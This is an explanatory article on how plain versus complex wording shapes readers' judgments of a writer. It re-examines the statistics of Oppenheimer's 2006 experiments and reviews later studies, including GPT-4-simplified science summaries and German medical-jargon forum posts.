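# Plain and complex wording: how word choice affects judgments of a writer's intelligence, credibility and persuasiveness

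## What makes wording plain or complex, and what do readers judge from it?

Readers judge a writer partly by word choice. Someone who writes "utilize" where "use" would do may seem educated, or may seem to be trying to look educated. In the best-known experiments on the subject, published in 2006, the psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer found that needlessly long words made writers seem less intelligent. Later studies have often found instead that complex wording makes writers seem more competent, while plain wording makes them seem more trustworthy and helps readers understand.

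The question became practical when companies began training language models (programs such as ChatGPT that write text in reply to a request) on people's choices between responses. If people tend to choose responses with a certain kind of wording, the models will tend to write that way.

The studies are hard to compare, partly because researchers mean different things by "complex". Plain wording means common, mostly short words in simple sentences. Complex wording covers rare, long or technical words and dense sentences, whether or not the content needs them. These features of complex wording don't always occur together in real texts.

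### Kinds of complexity

Word length, in letters or syllables, is the easiest property to measure. To measure rarity, researchers count how often each word appears in a large collection of texts and treat the seldom-used ones as complex. Long words are usually rarer, because the most common English words are mostly short, but there are many exceptions. Children know the four-syllable word "everybody", but most people who are not lawyers would struggle to define the one-syllable word "tort" (a wrong for which someone can sue). "Tort" is also jargon, a technical term familiar to specialists and mostly unknown to others. Some rare words, such as "erstwhile", are not jargon because they don't belong to a particular field.

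Lexical diversity is how many different words a text uses relative to its length. The most common measure, as *Is Trump's Vocabulary Poor?* (2026) explains, divides the number of different words (types) by the total number of words (tokens). "The dog saw the cat and the cat saw the dog" has 11 tokens and 5 types, which gives a ratio of about 0.45. A writer can score high using only short, everyday words by not repeating them. The ratio also drops as a text gets longer, because words like "the" and "of" are repeated, so comparing a paragraph with a book on this measure is misleading without a correction for length.

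Linguists also measure lexical density, the share of words that carry content (nouns, verbs and so on) rather than grammatical words like "the". *Is Trump's Vocabulary Poor?* notes that the distinction between lexical diversity, richness, sophistication and density is not fully clear, so it helps to check what a study counted before believing a headline about "complex language".

Sentence structure can also make wording more complex, even when length stays the same. "The dog chased the cat that ran" and "The cat that the dog chased ran" use the same seven words, but in the second, the reader has to keep the cat in mind through another clause before learning what it did. Linguists call this structure centre-embedding.

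Decent evidence suggests that these properties vary separately. Cardon and Doğruöz (2025), in *Readability Measures and Automatic Text Simplification*, computed 1,066 measures on English texts: 484 of word sophistication (mostly variations on word frequency), 376 of sentence structure, 168 of how well sentences connect, and 38 of diversity. The measures correlated mostly with others of the same type.

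Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models reshape the language of science*, analysed 21.36 million scientific abstracts published between 2020 and 2024. In 2024 the vocabulary became markedly more complex, with longer words and a higher share of content words, while sentence structure became simpler. Whether scientific English became more complex that year therefore depends on the measure used. Words in papers by Chinese authors also grew longer, by about 0.1 characters on average, relative to those in papers by British and American authors, with no significant change in lexical diversity.

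### Needless complexity and technical precision

Some complex wording serves a purpose. It is needless when simpler wording would keep the same meaning, and contracts are full of needless complexity. In *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language*, Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2022) investigated why non-lawyers can't follow legal documents. According to MIT News' *Objection*, they compared about 3.5 million words of contracts with film scripts, newspaper articles, academic papers and other writing to find features that were unusually common in contracts. They then gave non-lawyers either legal text or a version with certain features changed but the same meaning, and tested how well they understood and recalled it.

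Contract drafters often put a long definition between a sentence's subject and its verb, a structure called centre-embedding. Moving the definition into its own sentence helped readers more than any other change. Readers also understood and remembered more when the researchers replaced rare words, such as "lessee" and "lessor", with common ones, such as "tenant" and "landlord". The passive voice and blocks of capital letters, which people often blame, made no difference to comprehension.

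Legal theorists argue that complicated, related ideas need complex language to be unambiguous. Martínez and colleagues think this doesn't justify much of the complex language they saw, because they could replace many of the terms and unpack the embedded clauses without changing the contract's meaning.

The defence holds for some words. "Enzyme" has no everyday synonym, and a writer who avoids it must write something like "a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction". *Readable Contracts, part 2*, a column on contract drafting, recommends replacing rare words with everyday ones, but lets writers keep legal terms if they explain them. Ordinary-looking words can also have precise technical meanings. When a statistician writes that a result is "significant", changing the word to "important" simplifies the sentence but makes it wrong.

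Someone has to judge, case by case, whether a simpler version loses anything, and in an experiment this is usually the researcher who wrote both versions. In many designs, each reader who rates the author sees only one version, and those who see the complex one may assume that the long words were necessary.

### The Flesch Reading Ease formula

Researchers often boil all this down to a readability score, a number computed from word and sentence length that estimates how easy a text is to read. The most famous one comes from Rudolf Flesch, who published it in *A new readability yardstick* (1948) and later explained it to general readers in *How to Write Plain English*:

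Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Higher scores mean easier text. The scale nominally runs from 0 to 100, and Flesch set 60 as the minimum for plain English. In his own samples, comics scored 92, *Reader's Digest* 65, the *New York Times* 39, the *Harvard Law Review* 32 and a standard car insurance policy 10. The US tax code scored minus 6.

The sentence "We used the tool to help people find work" has 9 words and 10 syllables, so its score is 206.835 − (1.015 × 9) − (84.6 × 10/9) = 206.835 − 9.135 − 94.0, or about 104. "We utilized the instrument to facilitate individuals' acquisition of employment" has 10 words and 26 syllables, so its score is 206.835 − (1.015 × 10) − (84.6 × 2.6) = 206.835 − 10.15 − 219.96, or about −23. Both scores fall outside the nominal scale, which happens easily with single sentences. The formula makes more sense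 as an average over a longer passage.

| | "We used the tool…" | "We utilized the instrument…" |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the sentence | 9 | 10 |
| Syllables per word | 1.11 | 2.60 |
| Different words ÷ total words | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Share of content words | 67% | 60% |
| Flesch Reading Ease | 104 | −23 |

Syllables account for 126 of the 127 points between the two sentences, and sentence length accounts for the other one. Lexical density is a little lower in the pompous version. Lexical diversity is identical, because neither sentence repeats a word, so a study that measured only diversity would find no difference between them.

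Flesch's formula doesn't measure how familiar a word is. Replacing "lessee" with "tenant" helped readers of contracts, but it doesn't change the score because both words have two syllables. Flesch's counting rules also treat an abbreviation as a one-syllable word. "The PI sent the IRB the SOP" therefore scores about 115, easier than the plain sentence about finding work, although few people outside American research hospitals know the initials (principal investigator, institutional review board, standard operating procedure). Word order doesn't affect the score either. The two sentences about the dog and the cat get the same score, and so would a random shuffle of their words.

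This matters a fair amount in practice, judging by the best recent test. In *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 638 adults as they read news paragraphs. Participants saw each paragraph, at random, either in its original form or in a version that experienced language teachers had simplified. The simplified versions saved native speakers about 12 milliseconds per word and non-native speakers about 32.

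The researchers then checked whether the difference in readability score between each pair of texts predicted the difference in reading ease, measured by time spent on words, words skipped and backward eye movements. The correlations were low and often not statistically significant for Flesch's formula and most of the alternatives, including scores from recent language models. Word length and word frequency did better in most of the tests. The best predictor overall tended to be surprisal, which is how unexpected a word is given the words before it. A word with a one-in-two chance of coming next has 1 bit of surprisal, and a word with a one-in-1,024 chance has 10.

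Human ratings of simplicity don't match the formulas well either. Cardon and Doğruöz compared their measures with crowdworkers' ratings of 600 simplified sentences. The strongest correlation between any measure and rated simplicity was about 0.2, and none of the traditional formulas was among the ten most strongly correlated measures.

Flesch's formula does distinguish a comic from the tax code. But Gruteke Klein and colleagues found that the traditional formulas seemed to perform better when the texts being compared covered different topics, which suggests that they partly track topic. They are worst at comparing two wordings of the same content, which is the comparison that matters most for studying how wording affects readers' impressions of an author.

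### Processing fluency

Many explanations of why wording affects judgment rest on processing fluency, the felt ease of reading and understanding something. Familiar words and simple sentences increase fluency, as do a clear typeface, good lighting, being rested and having seen the material before. Fluency feels mildly pleasant, and it also informs readers' judgments, because they notice that something was easy or hard to read more readily than they notice why. A reader who struggles with a paragraph may blame the author when the cause is a bad photocopy. Once the reader recognizes the cause, the difficulty loses most of its influence on the judgment. The same feeling can also lead to different conclusions, depending on the question and on what the reader believes makes a text hard to read. A reader could reasonably take difficulty as a sign of either poor explanation or advanced material.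 Because fluency depends on the reader as well as the text, no readability score can measure it directly.

### What readers judge

Studies of wording measure several different judgments, and little can be inferred about the others from a result for one. Perceived intelligence is a reader's rating of how intelligent or competent the author is, which can be quite wrong. Perceived trustworthiness is a rating of the author's honesty and good will. Credibility depends on both, since a believable source has to know the facts and be willing to report them honestly.

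In an experiment reported in *From complexity to clarity* (Markowitz, 2024), 274 people in the United States read short summaries of scientific papers. They rated the scientist who had supposedly written each one for intelligence, credibility and trustworthiness, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). The complex summaries came from the journal *PNAS*, and the language model GPT-4 wrote the simpler ones. When the summary was simple, participants rated the scientist as more credible (4.72 against 4.47) and more trustworthy (4.70 against 4.42), but less intelligent (5.00 against 5.15).

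The gaps are small, but they go in opposite directions, which an average would have hidden. The three ratings were statistically consistent enough for Markowitz to combine them into a single index, on which the simple summaries scored higher, 4.81 to 4.68. A reader who saw only that result would conclude that simple writing improves all three ratings. In a second experiment, with 20 pairs of summaries instead of five, the intelligence gap remained, but the other two were no longer statistically significant.

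The "simple" summaries in Markowitz's study were also only relatively simple. Across the 800 pairs from which Markowitz drew the material, GPT-4's summaries were easier to read than the originals, averaging 17.6 on Flesch's scale against 12.9, but both sets were harder than Flesch's sample of the *Harvard Law Review*. GPT-4's summaries used more common words but were no different from the originals on Markowitz's measure of formal style. Because GPT-4 wrote one set and scientists the other, the two may also differ in content as well as wording.

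Agreement with the message is a judgment about the claim rather than the author. A study might ask readers how strongly they support a new tram line after reading an argument for it. A reader can find the author brilliant and still oppose the line, or be persuaded by the figures despite having a low opinion of the author.

Overall preference is the broadest judgment. Readers say which of two texts is better, or which they would rather have received. Their choice can reflect clarity, accuracy, length, tone and their impression of the author, and they never have to say how much each one counted. Comprehension is separate from all these judgments, since people can like a text they have misunderstood. Researchers test it by asking questions about the content.

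### How choices between responses train a model

Developers of language models most often collect judgments of overall preference. A model first learns to write by predicting the next word across a huge body of text, so it can produce many kinds of response, good and bad. Preference tuning then trains it to produce responses like those people chose. In the basic procedure, the model writes two responses to the same request and a person, called a rater, picks the better one. The developer gathers many thousands of these choices.

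The developer can use these choices in two main ways. One is to train a separate reward model to predict which response raters would pick, using a statistical model of preferences that turns choices into scores. The language model then writes many new responses, and training adjusts it towards those the reward model scores highly. The other is to adjust the language model directly on the pairs, so that it becomes more likely to write the chosen response and less likely to write the rejected one.

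Developers usually record only which response won each comparison. Suppose a rater picks a response because it gets a date right, and that response also uses the word "utilize". Training on that pair pushes the model towards the correct date and, slightly, towards "utilize". Over thousands of pairs, such accidents should mostly cancel out. They don't cancel out if raters systematically favour a style, or if a style tends to accompany something else they favour, such as longer or more thorough answers. In both cases the model picks up the style, and a developer can't tell from the choices alone which of the two happened.

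## What did the 2006 experiments on needless long words find, and how strong are they?

Many students use long words to seem clever. *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (Oppenheimer, 2006) reports a poll of 110 Stanford undergraduates, in which 95 (86.4%) admitted changing the words in an academic essay to make it sound more valid or intelligent. Nearly two-thirds said they used a thesaurus to do this.

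Using long words to seem intelligent could plausibly work, because people with large vocabularies do tend to be more intelligent. It could also fail if readers hold the effort of reading against the author. Oppenheimer ran five experiments to find out. He concluded that needless complexity makes readers think less of the author, and called the effect "extremely robust". Gaebler reported in *Bigger Isn't Always Better* that Oppenheimer's paper had won the 2006 Ig Nobel Prize for Literature, a comic award for improbable research.

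The 2006 experiments justify only limited confidence. All five were small, most of the results were borderline, and the complex texts were often clumsier as well as wordier than the plain ones.

### The three wording experiments

Seventy-one Stanford undergraduates acted as admissions officers in Experiment 1. Oppenheimer downloaded six personal statements for graduate study in English literature from writing-advice websites and took an excerpt of 138 to 253 words from each. To make a highly complex version of each excerpt, he looked up all its nouns, verbs and adjectives in Microsoft Word 2000's thesaurus and swapped each one for the longest alternative listed, unless the original word was already longer or no alternative had the same sense. For the moderately complex version, he replaced every third eligible word. He corrected the grammar where a replacement had broken it, for instance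 by changing "an" to "a".

Under this rule, "I want to explore the shape and the meaning of the novel" became "I want to investigate the character and the connotation of the narrative". Elsewhere in the essay, "know" became "recognize", "understand" became "comprehend" and "different forms" became "numerous manners".

Each student read one excerpt, decided whether to admit the writer, and rated their confidence in that decision from 1 to 7. Oppenheimer counted acceptances as positive and rejections as negative, so a student who rejected the writer with a confidence of 4 scored −4. The average was 0.67 for the original excerpts, −0.17 for the moderately complex ones and −2.1 for the highly complex ones. Nobody could score zero on this scale, so an average near zero means the students were split, with about as much total confidence behind the acceptances as behind the rejections.

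The moderately complex excerpts did not differ reliably from either of the other two versions. The evidence therefore supports a difference only between the least and most complex versions, and it's less clear that a few long words do any harm. Oppenheimer also concluded that long words hurt good and bad essays alike, because the effect did not vary significantly between essays. But he had only 70 usable answers for 18 combinations of six essays and three versions, or about four students for each. The experiment was probably too small to detect even a large difference between good and bad essays.

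Experiment 2 used two English translations of the same passage by the philosopher René Descartes instead of a thesaurus. Oppenheimer reasoned that translators keep the content but choose different words and grammar. Two independent raters judged Heffernan's 98-word version considerably more complex than Tweyman's 82-word version. Thirty-nine undergraduates each read one version and rated the author's intelligence from 1 to 7. Half were told that the author was Descartes, whom they had all read for a compulsory course, and half that the author was anonymous.

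| Average rating of the author's intelligence | Simpler translation | More complex translation |
|---|---|---|
| Students who thought they were reading Descartes | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| Students who thought the author was anonymous | 4.7 | 4.0 |

The simpler translation scored higher in both rows, by 0.9 and 0.7 points. Naming Descartes as the author raised the score about twice as much, by 1.8 and 1.6 points. Readers who already know something about an author may have little need to judge that author by wording.

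In Experiment 3, Oppenheimer simplified a complex text. He picked the abstract with the highest proportion of words of nine letters or more from 25 randomly chosen Stanford sociology dissertation abstracts, and took its first 144 words. He then replaced each of those long words with its second-shortest thesaurus entry, where the thesaurus offered a suitable one. "This dissertation" became "This thesis", and "institutional development" became "societal advance". The 85 undergraduates rated the author's intelligence at 4.80 on average when they read the simplified version and 4.26 when they read the original.

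### Fonts, toner and the difficulty of reading

Oppenheimer thought that long words lower ratings because they reduce processing fluency, the ease with which a text is read. Two further experiments changed fluency without changing the words. In Experiment 4, 51 students rated the writer of an admissions essay as less intelligent when the essay was in an awkward italic font than when it was in Times New Roman (4.04 against 4.50). In Experiment 5, 27 students read an essay printed either normally or with low toner. Those who read the faint copies rated the writer higher (5.0 against 4.0). Oppenheimer thought they recognized low toner as the cause of the difficulty and overcorrected for it.

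The two results fit the fluency theory only if students failed to discount the font. Yet the instructions were in the same font as the essay so that students would attribute it to the experimenter, and the five students Oppenheimer interviewed afterwards did. They knew that the font had nothing to do with the writer, just as students in the toner experiment knew this about the toner. Oppenheimer acknowledges that how obvious a cause must be before people discount it varies with the situation. But without a separate measure of obviousness, either a drop or a rise in ratings can count as support for the theory.

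The more direct evidence is a mediation analysis, which tests whether one thing affects another through a third. In each of the wording experiments, students judged the author, then rated how hard the passage was to understand. If long words lower judgments of the author by making the text harder to understand, the link between complex wording and those judgments should be weaker among readers who found the text about equally hard.

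In Experiment 1, the correlation shrank from −.24 to −.14, and the mediation was statistically significant. The correlation went from −.30 to −.24 in Experiment 2 and barely changed in Experiment 3, from −.213 to −.196. Neither mediation test was close to significant. Oppenheimer correctly points out that his test is conservative, but the largest of the three samples gave the weakest result.

Even the positive result in Experiment 1 has another possible explanation. Students rated the essay's difficulty after judging its author, so some may have decided that the author was a poor writer and then reported that the essay was hard to follow. Oppenheimer says other factors were certainly involved, such as what readers think the author intended and how complex they expect a given kind of text to be.

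### How strong the statistics are

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if wording had no effect. Psychologists usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below .05. A two-sided test counts differences in either direction, while a one-sided test counts only those in the predicted direction, which halves the p-value. Two-sided tests suit the main question here because Oppenheimer set out to learn whether long words help or hurt.

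Oppenheimer reported most of his p-values only as "below .05", but he also published the test statistics. The last column of this table shows two-sided p-values recomputed from those statistics.

| Result | Students | Test statistic | p-value in the paper | Two-sided p-value, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, differences among the three versions | 70 | F(2, 70) = 2.46 | below .05 | .09 |
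| Experiment 1, correlation of complexity with admission rating | 70 | r(69) = −.24 | below .05 | .04 |
| Experiment 2, Descartes translations | 39 | F(1, 39) = 3.65 | below .05 | .06 |
| Experiment 3, sociology abstract | 85 | t(83) = 1.988 | below .05 | .05 |
| Experiment 4, font | 51 | t(49) = 1.69 | below .05, one-sided | .10 |
| Experiment 5, low toner and intelligence | 27 | t(25) = 2.72 | below .05 | .01 |

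Only one result in the table has a p-value clearly below .05, and in that one, text that was harder to read *helped* the writer. The results against complex wording all have p-values close to .05.

Experiment 1 appears twice because Oppenheimer tested it in two ways. The F statistic tests whether any of the three averages differ, and with this many students it would have to reach about 3.13 to be significant. The correlation is a narrower test of whether ratings tend to fall as complexity rises. It is arguably the fairer test, because the averages do fall in that order. Still, the result is not secure, because both tests are reasonable and only the correlation was significant.

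Halving the recomputed p-values for Experiments 1 and 2 would bring them below .05, so Oppenheimer may have used one-sided tests there without saying so. He did say he used one in Experiment 4. That explanation can't apply to the first row of the table, because a test of three averages at once has no direction and therefore no one-sided version.

The paper also contains smaller errors. The second number in the brackets after F should be the number of students minus the number of groups. Oppenheimer printed 70 instead of 52 for the full design of Experiment 1 (70 students minus 18 combinations) and 39 instead of 35 for Experiment 2 (39 students minus four groups). Correcting both barely changes the p-values. In Experiment 3, one correlation has the wrong sign, because the printed value would mean that students found the complex version easier to understand.

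Errors like these are common and don't necessarily mean bad faith. In *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental linguistics*, Etemady and Roettger checked 82,991 tests from 13,065 articles published between 2000 and 2023. Of the articles that used this kind of significance test, 49% had at least one p-value that didn't match the statistics behind it.

The bigger problem is sample size. Researchers often express the difference between two groups in standard deviations, written *d*. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) gives the usual benchmarks of 0.5 for a medium effect and 0.8 for a large one. In Experiment 3, *d* was 0.44. If the ratings follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen reader of the simplified abstract would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the original about 62% of the time. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

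Suppose that the true effect is exactly that size. An experimenter who wants an 80% chance of detecting it, with a two-sided test at the .05 level, needs roughly this many readers in each group:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² = 2 × 7.84 / 0.194 ≈ 81

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the effect. The exact calculation, which accounts for estimating the spread of ratings from the sample, gives 82 readers per group. Experiment 3 had about 42 per group, so its chance of detecting such an effect was only about 50%. The chance was about a third for the font experiment and about a quarter for the Descartes experiment.

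Small experiments also tend to overestimate the effects they detect. With 85 students, a difference much smaller than 0.44 could not have reached significance in Experiment 3. If the true effect were 0.2, the result could have been significant only if it were twice the true size. So 0.44 is more likely to be too high than too low.

In Experiment 3, the first 35 students filled in the questionnaire during a laboratory session. Oppenheimer then recruited 50 more outside dining halls, and he doesn't say why. If he had planned both groups from the start, there's no problem. If he added the second group because the first 35 answers were inconclusive, the usual threshold of .05 would be too lenient, because he would have had two chances to get a significant result by luck.

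Taken together, the results may be stronger than any single row of the table suggests. Three separate groups of students, reading three different kinds of text, all preferred the simpler one. Pooling the three wording experiments (converting each p-value to a z-score, adding the z-scores and dividing by the square root of three) gives a combined p-value of about .001, whichever of the two tests is used for Experiment 1. That would be good evidence if these were all the wording experiments Oppenheimer ran. Outsiders can't check this, because psychologists in 2006 seldom registered their plans in advance. One or two unsuccessful, unpublished experiments would weaken the case considerably.

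### What the altered texts tested

Even if the students did prefer the simpler texts, word length may not be the reason. Experiment 1 is the clearest example, because the thesaurus rule often produced the wrong word. "Numerous" doesn't mean "different", a "connotation" is only one kind of meaning, and "fellow students" became "associate scholars". After the substitutions, one applicant hoped to become a "firmer substantial citizen" and wrote "I anticipate to go", which is ungrammatical. These errors were arguably a good reason to reject someone applying to a graduate programme in English literature.

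Gaebler quotes a Harvard student who drew the same distinction. The student said that using a thesaurus makes you look like an idiot if you don't know what the words mean, but that more exact terminology would make you look smarter. Experiment 1 is mostly relevant to the first claim.

Oppenheimer designed Experiment 3 to answer this objection. He argued that if mechanically replacing words spoils a text, it should do so even when the replacements are shorter. The simplified abstract should then have received lower ratings than the original, but it received higher ones.

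This is a good argument, but it isn't conclusive, because the rule did more damage to the text in Experiment 1 than in Experiment 3. It changed 19 of 73 words in the first of the two passages that Oppenheimer printed from Experiment 1, and 6 of 66 in the passage he printed from Experiment 3. The mistakes in Experiment 3 were also harder to spot. A sociologist would object to changing "institutional theory" to "social theory", which is a much broader field, but most undergraduates would miss that and still notice "I anticipate to go" in Experiment 1. Experiment 3 therefore shows that light, mostly invisible damage doesn't outweigh the benefit of shorter words, but it can't show how much of the large drop in Experiment 1 came from heavy, visible damage.

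Experiment 3 also began with an extreme case, the abstract with the most long words out of 25. Students rated its difficulty at 5.6 out of 7, and the simplified version, which kept "co-evolution" and "denominational", still got 4.9. Because both versions were hard to read, a writer whose prose is already fairly readable can't infer much from the experiment about whether cutting more long words would help.

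The Descartes experiment hardly tests long words. Heffernan's translation, which counted as complex, has shorter words than Tweyman's, which counted as simple (4.3 letters on average against 4.6). The long, formal words, such as "endeavor", "principal" and "consideration", are in Tweyman's. Heffernan's is hard because its sentences are longer (49 words on average against 41), it uses "things" four times, and it contains phrases like "against what were to be cautioned", which read like Latin with English words put in.

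Oppenheimer concedes that one translator may simply have been better than the other. In that case, students were rating the overall quality of the prose, not only its complexity. In the appendix, Heffernan's version also has "pervious days" for "previous days". If students saw that misprint too, it may have lowered their ratings of the author.

Each of these two experiments used a single passage, so something peculiar to that passage, such as one ugly phrase, could have produced the whole difference. Researchers would need to test more passages, not just more students, to find out. Across all five experiments, Oppenheimer used eight texts, six of them admissions essays.

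### Who judged what

In Experiment 1, the students decided whom to admit but did not rate the applicants' intelligence. The two judgments overlap, but an applicant can seem bright and still be a poor choice. Oppenheimer also notes that students probably know applicants often use a thesaurus to make their essays more impressive, and may have marked them down for trying it. If so, they were reacting to the writer's apparent motive rather than to the difficulty of the words. Experiments 2 and 3 did ask about intelligence, and they are the two wording experiments that support the paper's best-known claim.

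Oppenheimer didn't ask readers in any of the experiments whether they agreed with the author, so the results aren't direct evidence about persuasion. He didn't measure trustworthiness either, though he thought wording might affect it. He expected the effect on each judgment to depend on how readers think clear writing relates to the trait they are judging. For example, he expected someone who thinks clear writers are sociable to rate a clear writer as more sociable. He suggested that the result for intelligence would reverse if readers came to think that hard text tends to come from clever people.

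Oppenheimer listed more limits than most retellings of the paper imply. The Stanford students were well educated and motivated, so they may have worked through the long words and seen how little substance there was, which other readers might not manage. Experts find the jargon of their own field easier to read than outsiders do, and they might take its absence as a sign that the author doesn't belong. All the texts were written, so the results may not apply to speech. Oppenheimer was also studying needless complexity, and he accepted that when a long word is the most precise or concise one available, using it might improve a reader's opinion of the author.

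Later authors have often simplified this finding. Markowitz, for instance, writes that people perceive scientists as more intelligent when they use simple words like "job" than when they use complex ones like "occupation". But Oppenheimer's students rated applicants to an English department, a seventeenth-century philosopher and a doctoral student in sociology, and "occupation" is an ordinary word, nothing like "firmer substantial citizen". Oppenheimer's own closing advice also simplifies his findings, since he tells readers that writing clearly and simply will make them more likely to seem intelligent, without mentioning the exceptions he had just listed.

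### Direct replications

In the two decades since the paper came out, nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the three wording experiments, which would repeat them with the same materials and procedure on new people. A replication would be easy to run, because the appendix contains the Descartes passages in full and samples of the other texts, and an online study could recruit several hundred readers in a day.

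Oppenheimer's paper is not in FORRT's *FLoRA Replication Atlas*, a searchable index of attempts to repeat published research. According to FORRT's *Has this study been replicated?*, the index covers more than 4,400 original findings. FORRT's page for *Applied Cognitive Psychology*, the journal that published the paper, lists 11 studies, only seven of which have a replication attempt on record.

The paper's absence from the index doesn't count against it. FORRT warns that a missing record means only that nobody has indexed an attempt, and Replication Index notes that psychologists rarely run direct replications. But without an indexed replication, the claim rests on the original statistics alone. When researchers have repeated large batches of older psychology experiments, findings with weaker original evidence have tended to fail more often, and most of the p-values here fall between .04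 and .10.

Other researchers have instead used different texts, readers and questions. Some of their results suggest the opposite about intelligence and competence. Nath (2007), in *Expectation States*, reported a pilot study in which people saw users of formal, textbook-like words as more competent.

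## Do later studies with ordinary readers agree?

In later experiments, non-specialists usually rated an author as slightly more intelligent or expert when the wording was complex, the opposite of what Oppenheimer found. They also tended to trust that author less. The evidence that complex wording reduces trust is somewhat better than the evidence that it makes an author seem more able, because the largest of these experiments found that jargon reduced trust but didn't find that it made the author seem more expert.

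None of the later experiments repeats Oppenheimer's design. Their texts were about science or health, and in most cases readers believed that a scientist or medical expert had written them. The results are therefore more relevant to experts writing for the public than to applicants deciding whether to use a thesaurus.

### Research summaries rewritten by GPT-4

When Markowitz tested simple summaries written by GPT-4, readers rated the author as less intelligent, whether the test used five pairs of texts or 20. The simple summaries clearly made the author seem more credible and trustworthy only in the test with five pairs.

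Participants never saw two versions of the same summary. In the five-pair experiment, each person read summaries of three papers and saw a randomly chosen version of each. In the 20-pair experiment, 250 new participants each read summaries of five papers. Markowitz told participants that he didn't expect them to know the topic and asked them to judge by how the summary was written. That instruction probably made wording matter more than it would to someone reading about a new drug they might have to take.

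| Simple version minus complex version, in points on a 7-point scale | Five pairs | 20 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| How complex the writing seemed | −1.50 | −1.10 |
| Author's intelligence | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Author's credibility | +0.25 | +0.08 |
| Author's trustworthiness | +0.28 | +0.07 |
| Agreement that AI wrote the summary | −0.42 | −0.18 |

The gap in rated intelligence is reliable but very small. In the five-pair experiment, whether people read the simple or the complex version accounted for about 0.5% of the variation in intelligence ratings (*d* of about 0.14). A randomly chosen reader of a complex summary would rate the author as more intelligent than a randomly chosen reader of a simple one would about 54% of the time. Readers did notice the wording, since the gap in rated complexity was ten times as large as the gap in rated intelligence.

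A typical rewrite would probably have even less effect, because for both experiments Markowitz chose, from 800 pairs, the ones whose two versions differed most in their share of common words.

He offers two explanations for the weaker trust results with 20 pairs. Simple wording may help more in some areas of science than in others, or the larger set may have contained weaker contrasts. Weaker contrasts can't fully explain the trust results, because the gap in rated complexity shrank by about a quarter between the experiments, while the trust gap shrank by three-quarters and the intelligence gap didn't shrink at all.

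Markowitz picked both sets by the same rule, so the 20 pairs presumably include the original five. If those five produced a trust gap of 0.28 again, the other 15 must have averaged about zero for the overall gap to be 0.07. On the same assumption, the other 15 had an average intelligence gap of about 0.18. So the trust advantage may have come from something peculiar to a few summaries, while the intelligence gap looks more general.

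A bigger problem is that the two versions had different authors. GPT-4 saw only the paper's abstract, and Markowitz told it to explain why the research mattered and to avoid numbers and acronyms where possible. The researchers knew the whole study. If they named a specific mechanism where GPT-4 mentioned possible benefits, readers may have been giving them credit for knowledge rather than for long words. Markowitz found that differences in subject matter couldn't explain why GPT-4's texts were simpler, but that doesn't rule out an effect of content on readers' ratings of the author.

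Readers were also wrong about which texts came from a machine. In the five-pair experiment, they agreed more strongly that a human had written the summary when it was GPT-4's (4.80 out of 7) than when it was the researchers' (4.29). The difference was in the same direction but smaller in the 20-pair experiment.

This makes the trust ratings harder to interpret. Participants rated "the scientist who wrote this summary" and also said whether AI had written it, with the questions in random order. By their second summary, they all knew that AI might be the author. Someone who suspected that AI had written a complex summary could have rated its author as less trustworthy for that reason alone. The suspicion gap and the trust gap both shrank in the 20-pair experiment, as expected if suspicion lowered trust, but two experiments are too few to establish a link.

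Simple summaries seemed to help people understand the research. In the 20-pair experiment, participants summarised each paper in their own words, and two language models scored those summaries for accuracy without information about which version each person had read. Those who had read the simple version scored higher. One of the two scorers was GPT-4, which may have given higher scores to summaries that echoed its own phrasing. On a multiple-choice question about each paper, readers of the simple version did only slightly better, and the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = .11).

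### Medical jargon in health forums

Researchers can avoid the authorship problem by writing both versions themselves and changing little besides the vocabulary. German is well suited to this because nearly all its everyday medical terms have Greek or Latin synonyms, like "blood pressure-lowering" and "antihypertensive" in English. In *How Experts' Use of Medical Technical Jargon in Different Types of Online Health Forums*, Zimmermann and Jucks (2018) used such synonyms to write forum posts about ten nutrition myths, including ones about coffee and dementia and how many eggs are healthy.

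Each of the 98 participants read ten posts, five with jargon and five without. Each jargon post also contained one complex sentence, which the researchers split in two for the plain version. The jargon and plain posts didn't differ in average length. The researchers told all participants that experts had written the posts. They told about half that the forum was mainly for medical experts talking to each other, and the rest that it was mainly for laypeople seeking advice.

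Participants rated the experts on 7-point scales on which low numbers were good. The scores here are reversed, so that higher is better.

| Rating of the expert | Posts with jargon | Posts in everyday German |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 5.18 | 4.81 |
| Integrity | 4.42 | 4.58 |
| Benevolence | 4.34 | 4.53 |
| All items combined | 4.70 | 4.66 |

Jargon made the experts seem more competent but less honest and less kind. The combined score barely changed because these effects cancelled out, as they partly did in Markowitz's combined index.

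Zimmermann and Jucks report a partial eta squared of .28 for the effect on expertise, .10 for integrity and .09 for benevolence. Here, this statistic is the share of variation associated with wording after setting aside stable differences between readers, such as some people rating everyone generously. It isn't comparable with Markowitz's 0.5%, which is a share of all the variation. In standard deviations, the expertise gap is about 0.47 and Markowitz's intelligence gap is about 0.14. Even that comparison makes the German result look slightly larger than it should, because averaging each person's ratings over five posts removes some of the noise.

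Readers might judge jargon less harshly when an expert is talking to colleagues. In the advice forum, jargon lowered the expert's average ratings by 0.27 points for benevolence and 0.21 for integrity, compared with about 0.10 for each in the professional forum. But these differences between forums were not statistically significant, and 98 people are too few to establish whether the audience matters.

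The forum did seem to affect how credible readers found the information, which they rated from 1 to 5. In the professional forum, jargon posts scored higher than plain ones (3.05 against 2.97), while in the advice forum plain posts scored higher (3.00 against 2.90). Zimmermann and Jucks conclude that experts should match their language to their audience, but this is weak evidence for that advice. The differences are a tenth of a point or less, and the reported p-value of .04 is one-sided. The conventional two-sided value, calculated from F(1, 95) = 3.10, is about .08.

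All their tests were one-sided, but this matters much less for the ratings of the experts, because the effects of jargon on rated expertise, integrity and benevolence would all easily be significant in two-sided tests.

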